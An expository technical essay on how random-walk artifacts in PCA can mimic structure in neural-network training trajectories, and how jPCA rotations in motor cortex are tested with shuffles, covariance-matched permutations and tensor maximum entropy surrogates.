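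The plot of squared distance against separation distinguishes these processes more directly than an arch does:

| Process | Squared distance between points h steps apart | Effect on the PCA shares |
|---|---|---|
| Plain walk | h | 6/(π²k²) |
| Momentum γ | Grows like h² at first, then like h | More on the first few components |
| Drift m | h + m²h² | More on the first component |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck, on the shell | 2r²(1 − (1 − α)ʰ), levelling off at 2r² | More even across the slow components |

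### Two trained models

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein first checked the theory on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Its projections were nearly indistinguishable from the predicted Lissajous curves. They then trained two image classifiers and ran PCA on the weights at the beginning, middle and end of training.

The first was a linear model trained for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. Early in training, its path was more directed than a random walk. By the middle of training, the variance outside the first component was spread more evenly, as in an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck walk.

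The second was ResNet-50, a deep network of about 25 million weights, trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. PCA was infeasible on that many weights, so they first projected them randomly into 30,000 dimensions. In windows of 1,500 consecutive steps, the spectrum matched that of a random walk except for a dominant first component, which suggests drift. The arches were almost identical to those of a random walk, except that their ends turned slightly outward.

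*The purposeful drunkard* goes too far when it treats walk-like behaviour as a sign that a process isn't learning. ResNet-50 was clearly learning, because it reached 71 percent accuracy on images it had not trained on. The useful part of each update can be much smaller than the noise and still add up to a large change. The match with a random walk shows only that the arch carries no information about what the network learned.

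### Random-walk baselines in later studies

Later studies have started to use random walks as a baseline, but the comparison depends on how the walk is constructed. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. Some of these networks grok: they memorize the training examples and only much later start to solve new ones. In these runs, the first principal component of the attention weights explained 68 to 83 percent of the variance. Xu reports that this is 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk null and concludes that smoothness doesn't explain it.

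That rules out a plain walk, but even a modest excess amounts to many standard deviations here, because each weight matrix has 16,384 entries and the walk's own share hardly varies in so many dimensions. A walk with moderate drift would also reach 80 percent. The result therefore supports steady movement in one direction more than it supports Xu's description of weights confined to a special surface. Xu also found that networks failed to grok when he suppressed gradient movement outside the leading directions. That finding concerns which movements training needs and doesn't depend on these percentages.

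*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) applies PCA to 51 checkpoints without the usual subtraction of the mean and finds that a single direction dominates. It argues that centring would remove the steady drift, but centring only shifts the whole path, so the drift remains. Skipping centring also changes the null. For a plain random walk measured from its starting point, the first uncentred component explains 8/π², or 81 percent, of the variation, compared with 61 percent after centring. The surrogate walks therefore need uncentred PCA too.

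The number of checkpoints also affects how many components a path needs. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) trains a single input vector from which a language model can reproduce a text, and lengthens the text in stages. With one token added per stage, the vector encoded 334 tokens on average, and 33 components explained 99 percent of the variance in its path. With 128 tokens added per stage, 2.4 components were enough, but there were only about three stages, and a path through three points never needs more than two components. By the formula above, a random walk of 334 points with equal steps needs about 59 components. The real path is simpler than that, but unequal steps could account for some of the difference. Surrogate walks that copy the real step lengths and randomize only the directions would test this.

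### Turning points and stages of development

The commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* who linked the arch's bend to the midpoint of development also warns against dismissing every Lissajous curve. The commenter conjectures that in PCA these curves serve as coordinates for real stages, with the first component tracking time, the second dividing it into halves, and later ones dividing it further.

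Researchers who have published on such stages accept the random-walk objection. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran PCA on a small language model's outputs during training. The first three components explained 56, 15 and 7 percent of the variance, very close to the 61, 15 and 7 percent for a random walk. They call Lissajous curves the null hypothesis and say that a turning point alone is not enough evidence of a developmental event.

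Their case for stages therefore rests on measurements that don't depend on PCA. They used plateaus in the local learning coefficient to place boundaries at 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. This coefficient estimates a model's complexity from how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. Geometric features of the PCA curves appeared near two of these boundaries, at 7,000 and 17,700 steps. The boundary at 900 steps had no such feature, but other evidence supports it. The model's predictions were then closest to the frequencies of word-piece pairs, and removing its information about word order began to hurt performance. By the last boundary, the model had developed attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

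Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, have stronger evidence because they compared many runs. They trained transformers to infer a linear rule from examples and varied the number of rules in the training data. With an intermediate number, the networks first approached ridge regression, a general method, and then specialized in the rules they had seen. The second component turned when the loss on new rules was lowest. That minimum came at about 2,600 steps with 16 training rules and 14,700 steps with 128, and the turning point moved with it. Smoothness alone does not explain why the two move together. Carroll and colleagues say they interpret the turn as meaningful only because the loss on new rules corroborates it.

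Spacing the checkpoints evenly instead of logarithmically also changed the curves considerably. A surrogate walk should therefore use the same checkpoint schedule as the real run, and a proposed stage should still appear under a different schedule.

Plotting several runs together provides another check, because independent random walks in many dimensions head in unrelated directions. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) applied a single PCA to the training paths of Pythia language models of different sizes and found that the paths overlapped on the leading components. This overlap is evidence that the models share a course of development, but not that the course has separate stages.

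Measuring a turn in the training trajectory without PCA avoids the arch artifact, but the turn still needs independent confirmation. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on risky and safe financial advice in alternating phases. At each step they computed the cosine between two displacements from the current weights, one to the weights five steps earlier and one to the weights five steps later. A straight path gives −1, a complete reversal gives +1, and a high-dimensional random walk gives about 0, so a rise from −1 may only mean that noise has become larger than steady progress. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase but not in later phases, and such signals did not consistently match changes in how often the model gave harmful answers.

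## Rotations in the motor cortex

One curved path is weak evidence about the rule that produced it, since a random walk can trace the same curve. Recordings of an animal making many different movements, each starting from a different state of brain activity, can provide better evidence. If one rotational rule drives the activity every time, all the paths should turn in the same direction. *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2012) reported this pattern in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. The paper has almost 1,500 citations, according to The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper*. Later studies have disputed both its method and its interpretation, and their tests apply to any claim that a network's activity rotates.

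### The reaching experiment

Four rhesus monkeys reached for targets on a screen. On each trial, the monkey saw the target, waited for a go cue and then moved. Two monkeys made straight reaches at two instructed speeds, and the other two also made reaches that curved around barriers. Churchland and colleagues recorded 469 neurons with single electrodes and another 364 units with implanted arrays. Each of their nine datasets covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach, called conditions. They averaged each neuron's firing rate over many nearly identical trials of each condition.

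They wanted to decide between two accounts of these firing rates. In the representational account, each neuron's rate is a function of features of the movement, such as hand velocity or target position. In the dynamical account, the rates of all the neurons form a state r that changes according to its own rule,

ṙ(t) = f(r(t)) + u(t),

where ṙ is the rate of change and u is input from outside. Preparation sets the starting state, and the rule f then generates the movement.

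Over the first 200 ms of movement-related activity, the state turned in the same direction in every condition, even when two reaches went or curved in opposite directions. The preparatory state predicted where on the cycle each path began. The plane of rotation captured 28 percent of the variance on average, nearly as much as the second and third principal components together (29 percent).

Churchland and colleagues then simulated one population of neurons tuned to hand velocity and speed, and another tuned to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Neither population rotated consistently, and neither did recordings from the monkeys' muscles. However, the sum of two internal rotations, one fast and one slow, reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. This fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model has five free parameters for each condition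 (two amplitudes, two phases and an offset) to match one short, smooth curve.

Comparing fast and slow reaches is more informative. If neurons represented velocity, their activity should unfold faster in faster reaches. Instead, the rotation was slightly slower in fast reaches than in slow ones, at 8.8 versus 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 versus 13.5 in the other. This counts against simple velocity tuning, although any fixed sequence of responses triggered by the go cue would also run at the same speed regardless of how fast the reach was.

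### How jPCA finds a rotation

Churchland and colleagues designed a method called jPCA to find these planes. It has seven steps:

1. Divide each neuron's firing rate by its range plus a constant, so that the most active neurons don't dominate.
2. At each time point, subtract the neuron's average across conditions.
3. Run PCA and keep the first six components, which gives a six-number state x for each time and condition.
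4. Take the difference between successive states as the derivative ẋ.
5. Find the matrix M_skew that best fits ẋ = M_skew x, allowing only skew-symmetric matrices, which change sign when transposed.
6. Project the data onto the plane that belongs to the largest pair of imaginary eigenvalues, ±iω.
7. Compare the fit (R²) with that of the best matrix M of any kind.

Skew symmetry forces the velocity M_skew x to be at right angles to x, so the state can circle the centre but can't move towards it or away from it. In two dimensions, the matrix has a single free number, the angular speed

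ω = Σ(x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁) / Σ(x₁² + x₂²).

The numerator is twice the signed area that the path sweeps around the centre, so jPCA measures much the same thing as Terzić's loop statistic. Clockwise and anticlockwise paths cancel in this sum, so jPCA finds a rotation only if most conditions turn the same way.

In six dimensions, a skew-symmetric matrix has 15 free parameters and an unconstrained one has 36. The ratio of the two fits' R² values measures how much of the linearly predictable change is pure rotation, and it can be close to 1 even if both fits are poor.

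### Two neurons with a lag

Suppose neuron A's firing rate is a bell-shaped bump that peaks at 100 ms, and neuron B's is the same bump 50 ms later. Each bump has a standard deviation of 50 ms.

| Time (ms) | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 150 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 250 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Plotting B against A gives an anticlockwise loop, although neither neuron oscillates or influences the other. Without the lag, the path would go out and back along the diagonal.

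For bumps of width s and lag δ, the term x₁ẋ₂ − x₂ẋ₁ equals (δ/s²)x₁x₂, which is positive at every moment. The formula above then gives

ω = (δ/2s²) exp(−δ²/4s²),

or 7.8 radians per second in this example, a little below the speeds in the monkeys. The ratio of the two fits is 1 − exp(−δ²/2s²). It is 0.39 for a lag of 50 ms and 0.86 for a lag of 100 ms. At 100 ms, however, the rotational matrix explains only 27 percent of the variance in the derivative and the unconstrained matrix only 31 percent. A paper that reports the ratio should therefore report both fits as well.

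The subtraction in step 2 changes what jPCA can detect. Suppose both bumps are half as high in a second condition. Subtracting the average leaves a quarter-size loop in the first condition and the same loop rotated 180 degrees about the centre in the second. Both turn anticlockwise, much like the loops in the published plots. But if each neuron's height varies independently between conditions, one neuron is above its average while the other is below in about half of the conditions. Those loops turn clockwise and cancel the anticlockwise ones. If every condition is identical, the subtraction leaves only noise.

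### What the first shuffles destroyed

Churchland and colleagues ran several shuffle controls to check that jPCA doesn't find rotations in just any complicated set of responses. Pandarinath, Gilja and colleagues (2015) repeated these controls in *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements in people with ALS*, using recordings from two people with ALS who moved a cursor to eight targets with an index finger on a touchpad. The strongest plane of rotation captured 61 percent of the variance in one participant and 27 percent in the other.

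For each electrode in turn, the main control inverted the movement response in a random half of the conditions. Inverting the response around its first value kept it continuous with the activity before the movement. Each response stayed as complex as before, but in 300 such shuffles, rotation explained a much smaller share of the changes in state.

The two-neuron example shows why this result doesn't establish a dynamical system. In about half of the conditions, the shuffle inverts one neuron but not the other, which reverses the loop. It therefore removes the rotation whether it comes from a dynamical rule or from two unconnected neurons with a lag between them. The shuffle also weakens the correlations between electrodes, which spreads the variance over more dimensions and leaves less of it in the six components that jPCA keeps. The control does show that complicated responses alone don't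 lead the method to produce strong rotations.

Two other controls were milder. The first inverted every response in every condition, which keeps the rotations but breaks their relation to the preparatory state. The second attached the movement activity of one condition to the preparatory activity of another, using the same reassignment for all electrodes. Pandarinath and colleagues expected some rotation to survive both, so these controls mainly test whether the preparatory state predicts the phase of the rotations.

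### Response lags and the subtracted mean

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, argued that jPCA mainly illustrates the lags between neurons. They reanalysed data from 218 units and 108 conditions in one of Churchland's monkeys. When they sorted the units by when their average response peaked, a wave of activity ran through the population. Sorting by peak time makes any set of responses look like a wave, but the same order also held, with some jitter, in individual conditions. Each condition contributes less than 1 percent of the average, so the sorting can't explain why the order held there.

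They then simulated 218 neurons whose only systematic property was their order. Each neuron produced a bell-shaped bump 1 ms after the previous neuron, with a random height in every condition. The results depended on the settings:

| Simulated responses | jPCA with mean subtraction | jPCA without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, same onset in all conditions | Noise | Circles |
| Ordered, onset 150 ms later in half of the conditions | Circles | – |
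| Simultaneous, with three different onsets | No circles | No circles |

Lebedev and colleagues attribute the noise to ill-conditioned data, meaning data that are too alike across conditions for a stable fit. In the two-neuron example, the reason is more specific. The directions of rotation cancelled because the heights varied independently. Shifting the onset moves all the neurons together, which makes the differences between conditions consistent again. In the monkey data too, jPCA returned noise after Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron, and circles came back once they delayed half of the conditions by 100 ms.

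A shuffle that removes the circles may therefore leave the sequence of responses intact. The simulations also show that a brain area's activity could rotate in jPCA merely because its neurons respond in a fixed order and the movement starts earlier in some conditions than in others.

Lebedev and colleagues also object that subtracting the mean across conditions violates the equation ẋ = Mx. The objection holds if M differs between conditions, as in their own example of springs with different masses. It fails if every condition follows ẋ = Mx + u(t) with the same M and the same input u, because the shared input then drops out and the deviations from the mean follow ẋ = Mx exactly. Churchland and colleagues subtracted the mean for a related reason, which is that jPCA otherwise often finds a rotation that is the same in all conditions and might have a trivial cause. *Pretraining of Embodied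 Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities* (2026) skips the subtraction and keeps 12 components, in order to compare the rotations with a model's behaviour around its fixed points, so its results are not directly comparable with those of standard jPCA.

In another analysis, Lebedev and colleagues used linear regression to turn the monkey data into a circle and a figure of eight, and the weights also worked on conditions left out of the fit. This is weaker evidence against jPCA than it seems, because regression can produce a chosen curve from a small part of each neuron's activity. jPCA searches only the six strongest components, and the plane it found there held 28 percent of the variance.

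### A permutation test that restores the covariance

Neurons in motor cortex are known to lead or trail the hand by different amounts, with a standard deviation of about 70 ms, but the original simulations of tuned neurons left this out. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning*, added these delays to 200 simulated neurons tuned to reach direction, and the population now rotated. Its ratio of fits was 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 they measured in recordings from one of Churchland's monkeys. They also noticed that the later principal components were the Fourier waves typical of phantom oscillations. Rotation in jPCA therefore can't distinguish the representational account from the dynamical one.

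Michaels and colleagues developed a covariance-matched permutation test to separate them. The test first reassigns each neuron's responses to random conditions, independently of the other neurons. This step destroyed the rotations in both the tuning model and a model built from two internal oscillators. The test then swaps pairs of conditions within randomly chosen neurons, keeping a swap only if it brings the covariance between neurons closer to the original. It stops at 95 percent similarity, usually after many thousands of swaps. Responses never move between neurons, so the order of the neurons stays intact.

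| Data | p-value |
|---|---|
| Direction tuning with delays | 0.71 |
| Tuning to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, with delays | 0.09 |
| Two internal oscillators | < 0.001 |
| Monkey motor cortex | < 0.001 |
| Trained recurrent network | < 0.001 |

In the tuning model, matching the covariance brought the rotations back, because they came from the neurons' delays and would appear under many assignments of conditions. In the oscillator model, each condition sets the phase and amplitude for the whole population, so a surrogate that mixes conditions can't reproduce the rotations. The cortical data behaved like the oscillator model. Lebedev and colleagues suspected that the permutations had merely made the data unsuitable for jPCA. That may be true of the first step, but it doesn't fit well with the rotations returning in the tuning model after the second step.

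Michaels and colleagues trained the recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another, to produce the velocities of reaches in 13 directions. A velocity-tuning model fitted to each unit's activity had an average adjusted R² of 0.63, even though the units' preferred directions changed during the movement. A dynamical system can therefore appear to represent velocity, so evidence of tuning is compatible with the dynamical account.

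The richer tuning model came close to passing the test (p = 0.09), and a more elaborate one might pass. A real dynamical system would fail if its oscillations had the same phase in every condition. In subsets of the monkey data, significance generally required more than 30 neurons and more than eight conditions, so the human recordings, with exactly eight, fall just short of the number of conditions generally needed. Cortical rotations are also stronger than those in tensor maximum entropy surrogates, which preserve covariances across time and conditions as well.

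### Sources of a real rotation

Even a rotation that passes these tests need not come from connections within the motor cortex. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a delay of 50 ms. They had to hold the arm still when a force pushed it in one task, and reach for targets in another. Kalidindi and colleagues also trained versions without recurrent connections, in which any change in activity over time had to come from the inputs. They compared the networks with recordings from monkeys. The table gives the R² of the purely rotational fit.

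| Signals | Holding still | Reaching |
|---|---|---|
| Network output layer | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| The same layer without recurrent connections | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Joint angles and velocities of the simulated arm | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Muscles of the simulated arm | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Monkey motor cortex | 0.41 | – |
| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The arm's motion explains how activity can rotate in a network without recurrent connections. When an arm starts to move, its velocity changes before its position does, and this lag is similar in every direction. When the task was to follow a target moving at constant speed, which disrupts the lag, the R² for the recurrent network fell to 0.13. That was still significantly higher than the R² for the surrogates, so a significant p-value doesn't mean that rotation describes the activity well.

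Arbitrary design choices also affected the R². When the feedback used hand coordinates instead of joint angles, the R² for holding still was 0.20. Drawing the initial weights from a wider, Gaussian distribution raised it to 0.50 for the same task.

Feedback from the limb can't explain the whole result in monkeys. Churchland and colleagues analysed 200 ms of activity, and the hand had not yet moved for about the first 150 ms. The activity before movement must come from inside the brain, whether from local connections, input from other areas or internal copies of the motor commands. Kalidindi and colleagues accept this and conclude that the rotation could reflect any weighted mixture of internal dynamics and input.

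*Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* reports a different result for a robot arm with artificial muscles. Activity in the controller's recurrent layer rotated, while its input layer activity and muscle commands did not. Activity in feedforward controllers, which have no recurrent connections, rotated much more weakly. These controllers also controlled the arm less well, so their weak rotation may reflect poor performance instead of the missing connections. In Kalidindi's study, the networks without recurrent connections did both tasks well, so that comparison is less confounded by performance.

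The robot study also isolated the strongest rotational axis and fed only its signal to the muscles. The resulting movement was roughly at right angles to the reach, and the study suggests that rotations help correct the path. But the controller normally combines this signal with others, so the experiment doesn't show that reaching would suffer without it.

### Travelling waves

Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, extended the response-lag argument to 59 recordings from five datasets. They modelled each neuron's response as a bell-shaped bump whose peak time depends on the neuron's place in the sequence. The covariance between two neurons then depends only on how far apart they are in the sequence, which gives the same sinusoidal components as the arches in smooth data. The rotation disappears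 if all the neurons respond at once. It also disappears if their responses no longer overlap, because the covariance matrix becomes diagonal. Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that a travelling wave is sufficient but not necessary for a single condition to rotate.

They also propose a measure that doesn't require PCA. It uses the matrix ẊXᵀ, whose entries are the products of one neuron's rate of change and a neuron's firing rate, summed over time. The measure is the total size of the imaginary parts of the leading pair of eigenvalues, divided by the total size of all the eigenvalues. It can be used to compare datasets of different sizes, but it can't identify the cause of a rotation. The two lagged bumps score 1, the highest possible value.

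A wave describes the order in which neurons fire, and a dynamical system is one way to produce that order, so the two explanations don't really compete. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* (2021) found strong rotations in a network trained on a decision task and called them a by-product of sequential activation, but the network's recurrent dynamics generated that sequence. Kuzmina and colleagues are right that rotations alone don't reveal the mechanism, but their wave model doesn't explain why the preparatory state predicts the phase, or why motor cortex data pass the permutation test that a tuned population with delays fails.

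Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex during reaching*, found no such rotations in the supplementary motor area, which also helps control movement. Other researchers found weak rotations or none in the motor cortex when monkeys grasped objects without reaching. Kuzmina and colleagues suggest that neurons may fire in a fixed order during reaching but not during grasping. These results show that smooth, complicated activity isn't enough for jPCA to find a rotation.

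### Averages, time windows and weak planes

The result also depends on how researchers prepare the recordings. In one grasping dataset, Kuzmina and colleagues found that activity in the somatosensory cortex appeared to rotate or not depending on whether they smoothed the firing rates with a width of 10 or 20 ms. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex during typing skill acquisition* (2026) uses a grid search to find periods with strong rotation. A surrogate test of that result would have to repeat the search on every surrogate.

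Most of these studies average over trials before they run jPCA. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, fitted it to individual trials of monkeys reaching. In one condition, the average rotation was only 0.05 times its standard deviation across trials, and the plot showed no coherent loops. Random fluctuations dominate the leading components of single trials, and jPCA can't find a rotation outside the components it keeps. Their own method, rotational component analysis, searches all planes for the one where consistent rotation is largest relative to its fluctuations. In the same condition, it gave a ratio of 0.89, so the rotation was present in single trials, but outside the directions of greatest variance.

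However, searching all planes removes a safeguard. Churchland and colleagues had restricted jPCA to six components so that it couldn't pick out a faint rotation from a high-dimensional space. In mice at rest, the new method chose a plane that accounted for 0.6 percent of the variance, while the first two principal components accounted for 87 percent. A search through 44 brain regions would find some rotation even in noise, so the loop on its own is weak evidence.

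Chen and colleagues have better evidence from behaviour. They chose the plane using only resting activity, then tested it while the mice pulled a lever in response to a tone that came at random times. The activity's position in the plane when the tone began predicted whether the mouse would respond. This relationship was about twice as strong as in the jPCA plane and near the top of the range for 2,000 random planes. In sessions held out from the fit, the position also predicted responses better than pupil size, a common measure of arousal. Noise in the resting data would not produce a plane that predicts later behaviour this well, but the result is still a correlation because they did not change the phase of the rotation.

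## Surrogates that keep covariances across time, neurons and conditions

The first shuffle controls for motor cortex removed the rotations but also weakened the correlations between neurons, so they tested two properties at once. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) proposed a general remedy in *Structure in neural population recordings*. Their surrogates keep the means and covariances of the real data across time, neurons and conditions, and are otherwise random. They call these means and covariances primary features. Neuroscientists already know that firing rates change smoothly, that neurons share patterns of activity and that similar conditions produce similar responses. A claim about the population as a whole adds something only if these facts don't imply it.

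### Two simulated populations

Elsayed and Cunningham used simulated neurons to show how an ordinary shuffle can mislead. In the first population, each neuron was tuned to a variable, and the claimed structure was a readout, a weighted sum of firing rates that follows the variable. The readout captured 99 percent of the variance in the original data, but only 61 percent after they shuffled the conditions separately for each neuron. By that comparison, the readout was highly significant (p < 0.001), but with surrogates that kept the covariances, p was 0.34.

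Correlated, tuned neurons always allow a readout like this. Suppose that two neurons both have firing rates of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four conditions. Their sum follows the condition exactly and captures all the variance. If a shuffle changes the second neuron's rates to 2, 4, 1 and 3, the neurons become uncorrelated and no readout can capture more than half the variance. The shuffle therefore shows that the neurons were correlated, which a researcher could have seen from their pairwise correlations.

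The second population was a true oscillator, and the statistic was the fit of a linear dynamical rule. The fit was 0.87 for the oscillator, 0.09 for the shuffled data and 0.65 for the corrected surrogate. The corrected surrogate has the same covariances as the oscillator but no oscillator behind it, and the rule still fit it three-quarters as well. A comparison with the shuffled data alone would therefore attribute almost the entire fit to the oscillation.

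### Restoring the covariances after a shuffle

Elsayed and Cunningham offer two ways to make such surrogates. One, corrected Fisher randomization, starts with the usual shuffle of conditions within each neuron. Each response keeps its whole time course, so the data stay smooth. The method then multiplies the shuffled data by a weight matrix optimized to bring the covariances across time, neurons and conditions as close as possible to those of the original data.

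The weights can restore correlations because they mix the neurons. If two shuffled neurons are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, replacing the second with 0.9 times the first plus 0.44 times the second gives them a correlation of about 0.9. The same weights affect the covariances across time and conditions, so the optimization has to balance all three.

These surrogates are mixtures of real responses, so they can retain properties that the stated null model doesn't specify. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* (Li, 2018) notes this disadvantage. The surrogates may then resemble the data more than they should under that model, which makes the test harder to pass.

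### Deriving the maximum-entropy surrogate

Tensor maximum entropy (TME) generates new responses instead of reusing recorded ones. It treats the recording as a tensor, here a three-way table with axes for time, neurons and conditions. It draws each surrogate from the probability distribution over such tables that has the greatest entropy among those with the required means and covariances. This distribution is the most spread out, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

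Let x(t, n, c) be the firing rate of neuron n at time t in condition c, after subtracting the means. The covariance across time is a matrix with one entry for each pair of times:

Σ_T(t, t′) = E[ Σ x(t, n, c) x(t′, n, c) ], summed over all neurons and conditions.

Σ_N and Σ_C are the corresponding matrices for pairs of neurons and pairs of conditions. To maximize the entropy subject to these constraints, give each constrained number a Lagrange multiplier and set the derivative to zero. The logarithm of the probability is then a constant minus each constrained quantity times its multiplier:

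log p(x) = constant − ½[ Σ L_T(t, t′) x(t, n, c) x(t′, n, c) + Σ L_N(n, n′) x(t, n, c) x(t, n′, c) + Σ L_C(c, c′) x(t, n, c) x(t, n, c′) ].

Every term contains a product of two entries of the table, so the distribution is Gaussian. The coefficients of these products form its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the entries. The L_T term links two entries only if they belong to the same neuron and the same condition. In matrix form, it is L_T ⊗ I ⊗ I, where I is the identity matrix and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which places a scaled copy of one matrix at each entry of another. The other two terms have the same form, so the precision matrix is

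Λ = L_T ⊗ I ⊗ I + I ⊗ L_N ⊗ I + I ⊗ I ⊗ L_C.

A sum of this form is called a Kronecker sum, and its eigenvectors are products of the small matrices' eigenvectors. If these are a time course u with eigenvalue αᵢ, a pattern across neurons v with eigenvalue βⱼ and a pattern across conditions w with eigenvalue γₖ, then u(t)v(n)w(c) is an eigenvector of Λ with eigenvalue αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ. The variance of this combined pattern in the surrogates is therefore 1 / (αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ).

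The time courses, neuron patterns and condition patterns are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrices measured in the real data. Only the values of α, β and γ are unknown. If the real data have variance sᵢ along time course i, the variances of all the combined patterns that contain this time course have to add up to it:

sᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ 1 / (αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ).

Each neuron pattern and each condition pattern gives an equation of the same kind. A computer can solve them together by minimizing

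Σ αᵢsᵢ + Σ βⱼrⱼ + Σ γₖqₖ − Σ log(αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ),

where r and q are the measured variances along the neuron and condition patterns. The slope of this function is zero exactly where the equations hold, and the function is convex, so the search can't get stuck at a wrong solution. A recording with 60 time points, 200 neurons and 100 conditions has 1.2 million entries and a covariance matrix with more than a trillion, but TME needs only 360 eigenvalues.

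An example with two time points and two neurons illustrates the method. Suppose the slow time course has a variance of 3 and the fast one has a variance of 1. Suppose also that activity shared by the neurons has a variance of 3 and opposed activity has a variance of 1. The table compares the TME variances with those obtained by multiplying the two sets of variances and rescaling.

| Combined pattern | TME | Multiplication |
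|---|---|---|
| Slow and shared | 2.37 | 2.25 |
| Slow and opposed | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Fast and shared | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Fast and opposed | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Both columns satisfy the constraints, since the variances of the slow patterns add up to 3 and those of the fast ones to 1. The entropy of a Gaussian grows with the product of its variances, which is 0.35 for TME and 0.32 for multiplication, so TME has the higher entropy. Multiplication therefore adds an assumption about how time and neurons combine that the covariances don't require.

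To generate a surrogate, the analyst draws an independent Gaussian number for each combined pattern, scales it to the right variance for that pattern, adds up the patterns weighted by these numbers, and puts the means back. The covariances vary somewhat between surrogates but match the real ones on average.

### Surrogate types T, TN and TNC

An analyst can also keep only some of the covariances. Elsayed and Cunningham name the resulting surrogates after the ones they keep.

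| Type | Covariances kept | Resulting data |
|---|---|---|
| T | Time | Each neuron follows its own random path in each condition, and the paths are as smooth as the real ones on average |
| TN | Time and neurons | Neurons also rise and fall together as in the data, but different conditions have unrelated responses |
| TNC | Time, neurons and conditions | Conditions with similar responses in the data also have similar responses in the surrogate |

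For type T, with N neurons and C conditions, the solution to the equations is αᵢ = NC/sᵢ, so every response is an independent draw from the same smooth process. This is a weak null model for a population, because the variance spreads over as many dimensions as there are neurons. A TNC surrogate keeps the common time courses, neuron patterns and condition patterns, but it still combines them at random. A claim can therefore pass the test if it depends on a specific combination, such as one group of neurons that varies with one feature of the task.

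### Stimulus and decision in prefrontal cortex

Elsayed and Cunningham applied the method to two published findings. The first concerned the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that felt two vibrations in sequence and reported which had the higher frequency. Earlier analyses had found one readout of the population that followed the stimulus and another that followed the monkey's decision.

The decision readout was stronger than in the surrogates, but the stimulus readout was not, with p-values from 0.28 to 0.72. The stimulus readout does follow the stimulus, so the prefrontal cortex has information about the vibration, but tuned, correlated neurons would be expected to have a readout about this strong, as in the first simulated population. A paper could use the readout to decode the stimulus, but not as evidence that the population organizes the stimulus in a special way.

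### Why surrogates of motor cortex also fit a linear rule

The second finding was the rotation in motor cortex during reaching. Elsayed and Cunningham fitted a linear dynamical rule to the recordings and to each type of surrogate. The rule fitted the recordings better than it fitted any type of surrogate (p < 0.001). However, it fitted TNC surrogates far better than T or TN surrogates, so the similarities between reaches account for a large part of the fit.

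A small example shows why the covariance across conditions matters. Suppose two neurons have firing rates cos(ωt + φ) and sin(ωt + φ) over whole cycles, and the starting phase φ takes eight evenly spaced values, one for each condition. A single linear rule then fits all eight conditions with an R² of 1. All eight paths are also weighted sums of two paths, the one that starts at φ = 0 and the one that starts a quarter of a cycle later.

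A TN surrogate gives every condition its own random ellipse. Some of the ellipses run clockwise and others anticlockwise, so no single rule fits them well, and the average R² is below 0.1. A TNC surrogate builds all eight conditions from two random ellipses, which a single rule can often fit tolerably, so the average R² rises to 1/3. Surrogates built from K equally strong ellipses have an average R² of 1/(2K − 1). If the conditions differ only in the size of the circle, K is 1 and a single rule fits every surrogate perfectly, so the test can't detect the oscillator.

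*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* found the corresponding result in recordings by measuring how many basic patterns were needed to describe responses along each axis of the tensor. Recordings from primary visual cortex needed the fewest patterns along the neuron axis, while those from primary motor cortex needed the fewest along the condition axis. In idealized linear models, few patterns are needed across neurons when responses reflect external variables, because each neuron's response is then a mixture of the same few signals. Few are needed across conditions when the population follows its own dynamics, because the response in each condition is then a mixture of the paths from a few starting states.

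A dynamical system would itself produce the covariances that make TNC surrogates fit well, so their good fit is not evidence against such a system. Li makes a related point that in a circuit where one group of neurons excites another while suppressing itself, the correlations between neurons already contain part of the dynamics. Li also points out that the published TNC surrogates rotate too, and that a dynamical model of motor cortex resembles the surrogates as much as it does the recordings.

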